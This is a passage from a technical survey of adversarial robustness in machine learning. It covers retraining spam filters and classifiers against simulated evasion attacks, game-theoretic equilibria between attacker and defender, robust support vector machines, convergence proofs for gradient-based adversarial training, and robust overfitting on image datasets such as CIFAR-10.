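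They then tested logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a neural network with three hidden layers, using 2,000 word-frequency features for Enron and all 784 pixels for MNIST digits. The simulated attacker's penalty for changing an example grew exponentially with the distance moved, and a parameter set the penalty's weight. When the weight was low, the ordinary classifiers became much less accurate, more so on Enron than on the digits. The retrained classifiers kept high accuracy at almost every setting. On unaltered data, they were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones and sometimes better, despite the extra malicious examples in their training data.

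In most of these tests the attacker followed the model used in training, which favours the defence. In one exception, the filter was trained against an attacker with an exponential cost function and tested against one with a quadratic cost function, and retraining still helped. Another test used data from an experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. Li and colleagues trained against a statistical model of how those people behaved, then tested on the versions the people actually wrote. The retrained filter caught more of these than the ordinary one. The people were much worse at evasion than the automated attacks, so tests with automated attacks may exaggerate the danger from human spammers, though ten emails are too few to settle this.

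### One feature, three training procedures

A procedure can stop with a valid bound and still produce a useless classifier, as in this constructed example. Every point has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and one feature equal to $0.3y$. The classifier predicts the sign of the feature times a weight $w$. Training minimizes the hinge loss with no penalty on the weight, and chooses the smallest weight when several are equally good. The attacker can move any point of either class by up to 0.5.

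If the weight is positive, the worst attack moves a point from $0.3y$ to $-0.2y$, on the wrong side of zero. If the weight is negative, the worst attack moves the point to $0.8y$ instead.

Training on the clean points gives a weight of $1/0.3$, or about 3.33. The attacker moves the points to $-0.2y$. Refitting only to these attacked points gives a weight of −5, because $-5\times(-0.2)=1$. The attacker then moves the clean points to $0.8y$, and refitting gives a weight of 1.25. That weight is positive, so the attacker returns to $-0.2y$, and the weight alternates between −5 and 1.25 forever. The training loss is zero in every round, yet the next attack always succeeds on every point. A weight of −5 also misclassifies all the clean points.

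Now keep the clean points as well. After the first attack, the loss for each pair of clean and attacked points is

$$\max(0,\,1-0.3w)+\max(0,\,1+0.2w).$$

Raising the weight from zero lowers the clean loss by 0.3 per unit and raises the attacked loss by only 0.2, so training raises it until the clean loss reaches zero at 3.33, the weight the classifier already had. The attacker then produces $-0.2y$ again, which adds no new points, and the procedure stops. The final loss per pair and the loss on each attacked point are both 1.67, so the bound holds with equality, even though the classifier gets every attacked point wrong.

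The min-max problem counts only the loss at each point's worst position. That loss is $1+0.2w$ for a positive weight $w$ and $1+0.8|w|$ for a negative one, so the best weight is zero, with a loss of 1.

| Procedure | Weight | Training loss | Loss under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit to the latest attacks | −5, then 1.25, repeating | 0 | 5, then 1.25 |
| Keep clean and attacked points | 3.33 | 1.67 per pair | 1.67 per point |
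| Solve the min-max problem | 0 | 1 per point | 1 per point |

A weight of zero, which makes no prediction from this feature, is the right answer because the attacker can move both classes to the same place, where no classifier could tell them apart. If each point also had a second feature equal to $y$, the attacker could shrink it only to $0.5y$. A weight of 2 on that feature and zero on the first would then reduce the worst-case loss to zero.

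The bound of 1.67 is not very informative because a classifier that ignores its input has a hinge loss of only 1. The proof does not guarantee that the bound will be small.

### A proof that refitting can cycle

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that the cycle in the first row of the table also occurs with more than one feature. They studied a linear support vector machine and an attacker that take turns making their best response to each other. Given the label $y$, the features are independent and each feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$. The attacker can change each feature by up to $\epsilon$, so it can move a feature's mean to zero or past it if $|\mu_i|\le\epsilon$. Balcan and colleagues call such a feature non-robust.

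Their first theorem is that if a non-robust feature has a positive weight in one round, its weight in the next round is zero or less, and if the weight is negative, the next is zero or more. When the weight is positive, the attacker lowers the feature by $\epsilon$ in class +1 and raises it by $\epsilon$ in class −1. The feature's average in class +1 is then $\mu_i-\epsilon$, which isn't positive, so on average the feature no longer points to the correct class. If refitting kept the weight positive, changing it to zero would reduce the penalty on large weights without raising the average hinge loss, so a positive weight can't be optimal.

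Flipping signs alone don't rule out convergence, since the weights could shrink towards zero as they flip. Balcan and colleagues excluded this for data with one strong feature, which equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise, and $d$ weak features with positive means below $\epsilon/2$. When the attacker shifts a weak feature by more than twice its mean, the shifted feature is a better guide to the class than the original was, only in reverse. Many such features together predict the labels of the attacked data very well, so refitting relies on them. Under a condition on $p$, the weak features' share of the total squared weight is at least

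$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{(1-\epsilon)^2+\sum_j(\mu_j+\epsilon)^2}.$$

The share may be small, but it is above zero in every round, and so is the overall size of the weights. Since the weak weights keep changing sign, the model keeps moving by at least a fixed amount and never converges. The theorem requires enough weak features, a large enough penalty on the weights and a limit on the features' variance, so it doesn't prove that every linear classifier cycles.

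The same game does have an equilibrium, in which the attacker moves the strong features by the full budget but moves each weak feature only far enough to bring its average to zero. In the one-feature example, this is a move of 0.3 rather than 0.5. All points then lie at zero, so the loss is 1 whatever the weight, and if the weight is zero, the attacker gains nothing by changing its move. If the attacker committed to a move of 0.5 instead, the classifier could choose a weight of −5 and have no loss. Alternating best responses never reach the equilibrium because an attacker who faces a nonzero weight always prefers the full 0.5.

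Balcan and colleagues proved that all equilibria of the game give the same classifier, which puts zero weight on every non-robust feature. Solving the min-max problem directly also gives those features zero weight. They call such a classifier robust, but this is a weaker guarantee than a certificate for each input. They acknowledge that their definition uses only averages. Two classes count as separated if their means differ by slightly more than twice the attacker's budget, even though the attacker may be able to make them overlap almost completely.

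The paper's experiment on artificial data used a strong feature that was right 70% of the time and 2,000 weak features with a mean of 0.01, against an attack budget of 0.02. Repeated refitting gave perfect accuracy on clean data but zero robust accuracy. Minimising the exact worst-case loss gave 70% on both, the most the strong feature allows. These figures are exact for the test points because the distance from a point to a linear boundary is easy to compute. With these settings, the theorem requires $p$ below about 50%, so the experiment shows that the problem also occurs somewhat outside the range the proof covers.

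A second experiment, on MNIST zeros and ones with a budget of 64/255, took five gradient steps after each attack instead of refitting the model fully. By the tenth round, robust accuracy was about 20%, compared with 80% for the direct method. The weights also changed almost three times as much from round to round. But with one gradient step per attack, the two methods were about equally robust. Adding a second step reduced the robust accuracy of repeated training by ten percentage points.

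That result is relevant to deep networks because their training normally takes one small step per attack. It suggests that the cycle comes from fitting each set of attacks too completely before computing new ones. But the test used a linear classifier on two digits, so it is limited evidence about larger models or tasks. Balcan and colleagues say that their assumption of exact best responses may not hold in practice.

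### Learning as a game

Biggio and Roli presented game-theoretic methods as a sounder alternative to repeated retraining. These methods compute the outcome of the contest between attacker and defender directly, and differ in who moves first and whether one side's loss is the other's gain.

Globerson and Roweis (2006) considered an attacker who deletes features from the input, and Teo and colleagues (2007) allowed more general transformations. In both cases the attacker tries to maximise the learner's loss, so the game is zero-sum, and the learner minimises the worst-case loss. Suppose two features both equal the label and the attacker can delete one. If the classifier relies on the first, the attacker deletes it. The classifier then refits to the second, the attacker deletes that instead, and the classifier goes back to the first. The min-max solution gives both features equal weight, so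 that either is enough when the other is deleted.

For a linear score and a convex loss such as the hinge, the worst-case loss is a maximum of convex functions of the weights, so it is also convex and a solver can minimize it without cycling. The resulting classifier is the learner's safest choice against the assumed set of changes, but this result doesn't describe how an attacker with other aims would behave.

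Like RAD, the method of Teo and colleagues collects the worst transformed versions of each example during training. But it minimizes the loss on the worst version, while RAD minimizes the sum of the losses, and Li and colleagues stress that the two are not equivalent. The difference changes the result in the one-feature example. With the clean point and the first attack in the training set, the worst of the two losses is the larger of $1-0.3w$ and $1+0.2w$. It is smallest at a weight of zero, so the first retraining already gives the min-max solution.

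*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) gives the spammer and the filter separate objectives, because a spammer's profit is not simply the filter's loss. Both sides move simultaneously, and the paper states conditions under which the game has a unique Nash equilibrium. Uniqueness matters because if there are two equilibria and each player prepares for a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both.

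Their proof had a flaw, which Christian Kanzow found. It split a matrix into two parts, showed that the eigenvalues of each part had positive real parts, and concluded that the whole matrix had the same property. That doesn't follow. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&10\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\10&1\end{pmatrix}$$

both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has eigenvalues of 12 and −8. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, replaced the theorem.

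The corrected paper shows that at least one equilibrium exists if both sides' losses are smooth and convex in the classifier's score, their penalties for large weights and large changes are strongly convex, and their sets of possible moves are closed, bounded and convex. A convex set includes every point between any two allowed moves, but a message either contains a word or doesn't, so the theorem doesn't directly cover filters with binary word features. Guaranteeing only one equilibrium requires further conditions on the losses, the penalties and the relative costs. Brückner and colleagues also derived algorithms that find the equilibrium, including versions of logistic regression and the support vector machine.

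Even a unique equilibrium is a good guide only if the spammer plays it. According to Brückner and colleagues, that requires each side to move without seeing the other's choice, know the other's cost function and options, and act rationally. They note that whether the two sides move simultaneously depends on the application.

If the attacker can study the finished classifier, a Stackelberg game fits better. In this game, a leader commits to a move, and a follower sees it and responds. In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer treated the learner as the leader, which leads to an optimisation problem that contains the attacker's own. Li and Vorobeychik used a mixed integer program to solve a problem of this type exactly for linear filters with binary features. Their method, which served as the benchmark for RAD, produced more robust filters than several earlier methods, but it could handle only dozens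 of features, whereas RAD handled thousands.

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, described the adaptive filter of 2004 as part of a seemingly never-ending game and asked where it might end. In one of their examples, a detector flags any computer that sends more than a certain number of emails a day. A spammer can send fewer emails to escape detection, but sending too few isn't profitable. The detector's owner can lower the threshold further, but would then flag too many innocent computers. At some point, neither side gains by changing its strategy.

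Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues had the attacker move first because the defender can retune the detector after seeing the new behaviour. They estimated the equilibrium by random search and used it to decide which features were worth collecting, since a feature that works well at first may be useless once attackers have adapted. Their model assumes each side knows the other's payoffs and is meant mainly to predict long-run performance.

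Whether an equilibrium exists can depend on small details of the model. Pinot and colleagues (2020) proved that no equilibrium exists between a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attacker if the attacker leaves an input alone when changing it would not alter the prediction. Balcan and colleagues contrast this with their own game, in which the attacker changes inputs whether or not this alters the prediction, and an equilibrium always exists.

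### Robust support vector machines

In 2009, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor showed when the min-max problem for a linear support vector machine reduces to ordinary training.

Suppose the attacker has a single budget $c$ to divide among all the training examples. Moving one example by a distance $a$ raises its hinge loss by at most $a\lVert w\rVert_*$, where $\lVert w\rVert_*$ is the largest change in the score per unit of distance. However the attacker divides the budget, the total loss can't rise by more than $c\lVert w\rVert_*$. Spending everything on one example whose loss is already above zero achieves exactly that. If no linear classifier separates the two classes, there is always such an example, and the worst-case loss is

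$$\sum_i\max\left(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\right)+c\,\lVert w\rVert_* .$$

The problem no longer includes the attacker. It is now a support vector machine with a penalty on its weights, which a convex solver can train without rounds of retraining that could cycle. As with the linear classifiers discussed earlier, the penalty depends on how distance is measured. For example, a limit on the total change leads to a penalty on the size of the largest weight, which encourages the classifier to spread its weight over many features. When each example has its own budget instead of a share of a common one, the penalty moves inside each hinge term, as it did for logistic regression.

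The equivalence holds for an attacker who can move any training point, legitimate or malicious, in any direction. Real spammers can alter only their own messages, and only in ways that keep the messages profitable. Li and Vorobeychik found that a spammer with a limited budget for changes could evade a support vector machine significantly more easily than the classifier from their Stackelberg game. The support vector machine used the penalty that matches a limit on total change.

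## Proofs about gradient-based adversarial training: does it converge?

Adversarial training of a deep network takes one small step per attack, unlike the procedures that provably cycle, which refit the model completely to each set of attacks. Whether it converges depends first on whether each step goes in a useful direction. The usual argument that the direction is useful relies on a theorem that J. M. Danskin published in the 1960s.

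### Danskin's theorem

For one training example, the worst-case loss is

$$\varphi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y).$$

To lower it, training needs to know how $\varphi$ responds to a small change in the parameters. The difficulty is that changing the parameters can also change which attack is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that for a very small step this doesn't matter. It requires a closed and bounded perturbation set and a loss that is differentiable in the parameters, with a gradient that varies continuously with both the parameters and the attack. If a single attack $\delta^*$ is worst, then

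$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\ x+\delta^*,\ y).$$

Training can therefore hold the worst attack fixed, compute an ordinary gradient and step the opposite way.

Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta=0.5$, and a change $\delta$ between −1 and 1 adds $2\theta\delta-\delta^2$ to the loss. The worst change is $\delta=0.5$, which adds 0.25. With that change held fixed, the slope in $\theta$ is $2\delta=1$, so training lowers $\theta$, say to 0.4. The same change now adds 0.15. The new worst change, $\delta=0.4$, adds 0.16, so the attacker gains only 0.01 by switching to it, and the worst case has still fallen by 0.09. With a step a tenth as large, the gain from switching would be a hundred times smaller.

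Most networks don't meet the conditions exactly because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The gradient can therefore jump when a unit's input crosses zero. Mądry and colleagues argued that this would not matter in practice, because training should never land exactly on one of these points. The simulated attack is a more serious problem.

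### When the attack is not the worst one

A gradient attack can stop at a point that is not a maximum. Suppose a change $\delta$ between −1 and 1 adds $\theta\delta^2$ to the loss, with $\theta=1$. The worst changes are −1 and 1, and lowering $\theta$ would reduce the loss they add. But at $\delta=0$ the slope in $\delta$ is zero, so an attack that starts there never moves. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ is also zero there, so training stops too. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a failure of this kind. Starting the attack at a random $\delta$ avoids this particular failure.

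A weak attack can also cause training to increase the worst-case loss. Suppose two allowed changes to an input give losses of 1.0 and 1.5, and the attack finds only the first. If lowering a parameter by 0.1 cuts the first loss to 0.9 but raises the second to 1.7, training will take that step, and the worst-case loss will rise from 1.5 to 1.7.

Mądry and colleagues knew that their attack might find only a local peak. They argued that the theorem still applies within a smaller region where that peak is the highest point. The step then lowers the worst-case loss within the region, which they counted as progress towards a robust model. This is correct, but in the example the change with a loss of 1.5 lies outside the region. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) is more cautious. It calls adversarial training a heuristic that has generally worked well,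 and states that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact.

### When several attacks tie

Even finding the worst attack may not give a step that lowers the worst-case loss $\varphi$, because several attacks can tie for worst, and $\varphi$ may then have no gradient. In that case, Danskin's theorem gives the rate of change of $\varphi$ in a direction $h$ as the largest value of $h\cdot\nabla_\theta L$ among the tied attacks. A small step is sure to lower $\varphi$ only if it lowers the loss for every tied attack.

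Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger corollary from the theorem. It states that the gradient at any one worst attack, if it isn't zero, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, showed that the corollary is false. Even with an optimal attack, a step in that direction can raise the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate.

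Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a set of lecture notes by one of Latorre's co-authors, gives a very short counterexample:

$$\varphi(\theta)=\max_{-1\le\delta\le1}\theta\delta=|\theta|.$$

At $\theta=0$, every $\delta$ gives a loss of zero, so all attacks are equally strong. If the simulated attacker returns $\delta=1$, the gradient is 1 and training lowers $\theta$, say to −0.1. The attacker then switches to $\delta=-1$, and the loss rises to 0.1. A smaller step would still raise the loss, but by less.

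The proof of the corollary correctly showed that $\varphi$ rises when the parameters move along the gradient. It then wrongly concluded that $\varphi$ must fall when they move the opposite way. That inference holds for a smooth function, but $|\theta|$, which is not smooth at zero, rises in both directions from there.

No step could have helped in this example, since $\theta=0$ is already the minimum. With two parameters, a tie between attacks can lead training to raise the worst-case loss even when another step would lower it. Suppose two attacks both give a loss of 1. Raising the first parameter by $a$ and the second by $b$ changes the first attack's loss by $2a+b$ and the second attack's loss by $-a+b$. If the simulated attacker returns the first attack and the learning rate is 0.1, training lowers the first parameter by 0.2 and the second by 0.1. The first attack's loss falls to 0.5,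 but the second's rises to 1.1. Lowering only the second parameter by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction, a method that finds such steps. It computes several attacks on each image and, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), searches for the weighted combination of their gradients that best approximates the direction of steepest descent. In the example, the gradients are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). Weighting them by one third and two thirds gives (0, 1), so training lowers only the second parameter.

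Exact ties are probably rare in deep networks, but near ties seem common. In seminar slides titled *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher reports that attacks on the same image from different starting points ended far apart but reached similar losses. A near tie can be as harmful as an exact one if the step is large. If the second attack in the example starts with a loss of 0.95, the same step raises it to 1.05, so the worst-case loss still rises. With a step a fifth as large, the two losses become 0.9 and 0.97, so the worst-case loss falls.

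One bad step also doesn't have to ruin training. After the step that left losses of 0.5 and 1.1, the next simulated attack should find the second change, and a step against it brings the losses to 0.6 and 0.9, so the worst case is now better than it was at the start. This may be why, as Cevher notes, the lack of guaranteed descent does not seem to matter in practice.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that their method gained robustness faster early in training, and was more stable, on networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (a common step that rescales the values inside a network). On networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, ordinary multi-step training still did better, and they acknowledged that current theory cannot explain why.

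### What can converge

Even if every step lowered the worst-case loss, training could end at a useless model. Many convergence theorems show only that training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. With ten equally common classes, a ReLU network whose weights are all zero is a stationary point. It gives each class a probability of 10% for every input, so no attack can change its predictions, but its loss is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, and it is right only a tenth of the time.

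A theorem might instead show that the loss against the simulated attacker becomes low. That rules out the all-zero network, but it doesn't guarantee the low worst-case loss the designer wants, because the network might resist only that attacker, as Pan's networks did after their collapse.

### Linear classifiers with separable data

*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) proves that adversarial training reaches low worst-case loss for linear classifiers. The proof assumes that some linear classifier separates the two classes. A classifier's margin is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training point, and $\gamma$ is the largest margin of any linear classifier. The attacker can move each point a straight-line distance of up to $\alpha$, which is less than $\gamma$.

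As with the linear classifiers discussed earlier, the worst-case loss has an exact formula and is convex in the weights. Because the loss is convex, the gradient at any one of the worst attacks is a subgradient, including when several attacks tie for worst. That is enough for subgradient descent to converge, even if some steps raise the loss.

For logistic regression, Charles and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss after $t$ steps is at most a constant times $(\ln t)^2/t$, so it approaches zero. The number of steps needed to reach a margin of $\alpha$ grows only polynomially with $1/(\gamma-\alpha)$. At that margin, no attack smaller than $\alpha$ can change the prediction on any training point. A similar result holds with high probability when each step uses one random example, provided the final classifier averages the weights from all steps.

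Ordinary gradient descent also approaches the largest margin on separable data, but the number of steps it needs can grow exponentially with $1/(\gamma-\alpha)$. If $\gamma=1$, raising $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles $1/(\gamma-\alpha)$ from 10 to 20. Ignoring constants, an exponential step count then rises from about 22,000 to 485 million, while a quadratic one quadruples.

The result depends on the gradient steps. Charles and colleagues also considered a procedure that keeps every old attack and, in each round, finds any linear classifier that labels all the collected points correctly. In the worst case, even with only two training points, the classifier can still have a small margin after a number of rounds exponential in the number of features. This can happen because high-dimensional spaces contain exponentially many directions that are all far apart, so the solver can keep returning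 new classifiers that barely separate the points. A perfect fit to all past attacks is therefore a poor guide to robustness, unless the solver is made to favor large margins.

This guarantees robustness on the training data, but only for a problem that designers could already solve directly. The proof depends on the exact formula and convexity, and a deep network has neither.

### Measuring the quality of the attack

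Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, allowed for an imperfect attack but required a measure of how imperfect it is. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the attacked image, $\delta$ the current change and $\epsilon$ the budget for each pixel. Their measure, the first-order stationary condition or FOSC, is

$$c=\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1-\delta\cdot g.$$

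This is how much further the loss could rise within the budget if its slope stayed constant. Suppose there are two pixels, the budget is 0.1, the gradient is (3, −2) and the current change is (0.1, 0.05). The first pixel is already at its limit in the direction that raises the loss. Moving the second from 0.05 to −0.1 would raise the loss by 0.15 × 2 = 0.3, which matches the formula's 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A value of zero means that the attack cannot raise the loss any further within the budget by following the gradient.

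On CIFAR-10, attacks with lower FOSC values did more damage. Wang and colleagues then trained networks on weak attacks first, gradually requiring lower FOSC values. On the wide network that Mądry and colleagues had used, this raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 45.8% to 48.7%. Under the strongest attack in the comparison, accuracy rose only from 46.8% to 47.3%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.3% to 85.0%.

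They also proved a convergence theorem. Over $T$ training steps, the average squared size of the gradient of the worst-case loss is at most

$$4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,c}{\mu},$$

where $c$ is now the largest FOSC value allowed. Here $\sigma$ limits the noise from using small batches, $\Delta$ is the gap between the initial worst-case loss and the lowest possible one, and $L$ and $L_{\theta x}$ limit how quickly the gradients change. Four times as many steps halve the first term. The second term stays the same however long training lasts, unless the attacks improve. With perfect attacks it disappears, and training approaches a stationary point. Wang and colleagues thanked a reader for finding a bug in the original proof.

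The remaining constant, $\mu$, comes from assuming that the loss is strongly concave over the allowed changes to each image, which means it is shaped like a single dome, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the dome curves. If that were true, much of the difficulty of adversarial training would disappear, because each image would have only one worst attack and gradient steps would find it. The worst-case loss would also be at most the loss found plus the FOSC value, so an attack could serve as a certificate of robustness whenever that total was low enough.

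The loss of a deep network usually has several separate peaks, and the FOSC value can be zero at any of them, however low the peak. Even logistic regression violates the assumption, because its loss curves upwards as the input changes. So does a ReLU network with the usual classification loss, wherever the input can move a little without switching any unit on or off. Wang and colleagues justified the assumption by pointing to a connection with distributionally robust optimisation. Adding a heavy enough penalty on the size of the change does make a smooth loss concave, but their training method sets a hard limit on the change instead of penalising its size.

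Their experiments also don't fully fit the theorem. The bound improves whenever the attacks improve, but replacing the multi-step attack with a one-step attack for the first 20 of 120 epochs made the final network more robust. The theorem can't explain this because it is only about the gradient of the loss.

### Random processes and very wide networks

In *An SDE Framework for Adversarial Training, with Convergence and Robustness Analysis*, Gu and Guo (2021) replaced the separate training steps with a random process in continuous time. They proved that the distribution of the parameters in this process converges exponentially fast to a unique limit, though the parameters themselves keep changing. A process could have such a limit and still move between robust and fragile networks forever, as long as the share of time it spent among each stayed constant.

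The proof assumes that the average movement of the parameters is bounded and that a strong pull brings them back when they grow very large. A penalty on large weights can provide this pull. The model also simplifies the attack by penalising large changes instead of forbidding them and by computing one change for the whole batch of images. Its approximation treats a multi-step attack as several steps along the original gradient, plus a small error, which leaves out most of what the attack gains by recomputing the gradient after each step. Gu and Guo bound the difference between their process and actual training only over a fixed length of time, but the limiting distribution describes the long run.

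Their analysis is more useful for explaining why adversarial training helps. Compared with ordinary training, their process has an extra term that favours parameters that make the loss less sensitive to changes in the input.

Proofs for very wide networks show that adversarial training can reach low loss, which matters more to a designer than reaching a stationary point. If a network is wide enough, its parameters barely need to move during training, so its output is close to a linear function of them and the training problem is nearly convex. Gao and colleagues used this in 2019 to show that the loss against the simulated attacker approaches the lowest achievable worst-case loss. Their proof needed a width that could grow exponentially with the number of input coordinates, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues reduced the required width to a polynomial for ReLU networks.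 Practical networks are still far narrower than the proofs require, and their parameters move much more.

*Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports that gradients are larger and vary more between batches in adversarial training than in ordinary training, which slows the standard method. It proposes limiting how much each image contributes to a training step and gives a proof about the rate of convergence, though faster convergence does not make the simulated attack stronger.

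None of these theorems covers the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues, which used a ReLU network of ordinary width, seven attack steps of fixed size and an ordinary learning rate. Given these results, the 2018 judgement that there is no formal guarantee of convergence still holds for that procedure, but no longer for gradient-based adversarial training of linear classifiers.

### Maximising the wrong quantity

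All these results concern the loss, but the designer wants to prevent errors. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. Networks train on cross-entropy because counting errors gives no useful gradient, and because cross-entropy puts an upper bound on the number of errors, so lowering it guarantees few errors. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argued that this reasoning works for the defender but not for the attacker, because raising an upper bound on errors doesn't necessarily cause any.

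An example from Cevher's lecture has four classes: dog, cat, frog and clown. One attack on a picture of a dog leads to probabilities of 0.49, 0.51, 0 and 0, and another leads to 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. The cross-entropy is 0.71 after the first attack and 1.35 after the second, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the second. But the network still labels that picture "dog", while the first attack, despite its lower loss, changes the label to "cat".

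Under Robey and colleagues' alternative objective, the attacker looks for the change that most increases each wrong class's score relative to the correct class's. The attacker then uses the most successful of these changes. In the example, the attacker chooses the first attack because it makes "cat" score above "dog", whereas after the second, every wrong class still scores below the correct one. If the attacker solves this problem exactly, the chosen change provably causes an error whenever any allowed change does.

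The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the attacked image. The two sides now have different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The attack also takes more computation because it needs a separate search for each wrong class, or nine per image on CIFAR-10.

Despite this objection, the min-max problem can still lead to a guarantee, because a true maximum loss below $\ln 2$ rules out any error. But when the maximum is higher, as it is for many CIFAR-10 images, training may concentrate on changes that don't fool the network and neglect others that do.

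Cevher compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, training each with a 10-step attack. Under a 40-step test attack, ordinary adversarial training reached 45.9% accuracy at its best epoch but only 39.5% at the last. The new method reached 45.2% and 45.0%, so its main advantage was that robustness barely declined late in training. Its accuracy on unaltered images at the last epoch was also slightly higher, at 85.3% compared with 83.2%. With a 20-step attack in training, the new method's robust accuracy rose to 49.2% at its best epoch and 48.7% at the last, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to about 82%.

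The new objective still leaves a hard search, because the difference between two class scores in a deep network can have many peaks too.

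## From robustness on training data to robustness on new data

Even if training reduced the true worst-case loss to zero on every training image, new images would still be open to attack. The network could misclassify small regions of inputs around them. These regions would hardly affect its ordinary accuracy, but an attacker could reach them from many inputs.

Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the correct label is always +1. A classifier gives the wrong label in ten widely spaced intervals, each 0.01 wide, so its ordinary error is 0.1%. An attacker who can move an input by up to 1 can push any input within 1 of an interval into it. Each interval therefore causes errors across a stretch 2.01 wide, and the error under attack is 20.1%. If no training example lies in any of those stretches, the training error under attack is zero.

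### Robust overfitting

Ordinary deep networks rarely get worse on new data when training continues past the point where they fit the training set, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained networks do. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and lowered the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. Shortly after the first reduction, the error on test photographs under a 10-step attack fell to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

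The same thing happened on other datasets, including SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street.

| Dataset | Budget per pixel | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The final ImageNet figure is uncertain because the error varied by about nine points over the last five epochs. When the limit was on straight-line distance instead of the change to each pixel, the error rose slightly on SVHN, from 25.2% to 26.4%, and sharply on ImageNet, from 63.0% to 94.8%. Meanwhile, the network keeps getting more robust on its training images, unlike in catastrophic overfitting, where one-step training suddenly stops protecting against multi-step attacks.

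The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the network as it was after the epoch with the lowest robust error on held-out images. With 1,000 held-out images and a smaller network, Rice and colleagues reached a robust test error of 46.9%. Choosing the epoch on the test images themselves would have given 46.7%, so the held-out images worked nearly as well.

Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress since the work of Mądry and colleagues. The 43.4% robust error reported for TRADES depended on stopping training soon after the first reduction in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. Ordinary multi-step training with early stopping reached 42.3% on the same kind of network under the same 20-step attack.

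Rice and colleagues tried several other ways to reduce overfitting, such as penalising large weights, masking part of each image and blending pairs of images. At the end of training, these left robust errors between 48.8% and 55.2%, all worse than early stopping alone. Wider networks did better on new images, but they too got worse late in training. Only extra data clearly helped. Adding 500,000 photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier, and stopping early, lowered the error to 40.2%.

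### How many examples robust learning needs

The benefit of extra photographs fits an earlier suggestion that the training sets are too small. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) described a CIFAR-10 network that classified its whole training set correctly under attack. On new photographs, it was about 87% accurate without an attack and 47% accurate with one. They also proved that, for a simple kind of data, robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning.

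Each input in their model has $d$ features. In class +1 the features have average values given by an unknown vector $\theta^*$ of length $\sqrt d$, so a typical entry has size 1. In class −1 the averages are $-\theta^*$. Every feature also has random noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$. A single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with an ordinary error of at most 1%. For an attacker who can change each feature by up to $\epsilon$, the number of examples $n$ needed for robust learning satisfies

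$$\frac{c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\ \le\ n\ \le\ C\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d,$$

where $c$ and $C$ are constants and the upper limit applies to budgets that are neither very small nor above 1/4. With fewer examples than the lower limit, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of about one half, however much computing power it has. A classifier that always gives the same answer does as well.

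With 10,000 features, one training example can be enough for ordinary accuracy but not for robustness. Suppose each feature's average is +1 or −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies its one example by the label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels out on a new input. The score for the correct class averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right.

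The attacker can exploit every noisy weight. The weights' absolute values sum to about 40,700, so changing each feature by 0.5 lowers the score by 20,300 and nearly always succeeds. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of five. The sum then falls to 11,700 and the attack lowers the score by about 5,800. The remaining 4,200 is six times the score's typical variation.

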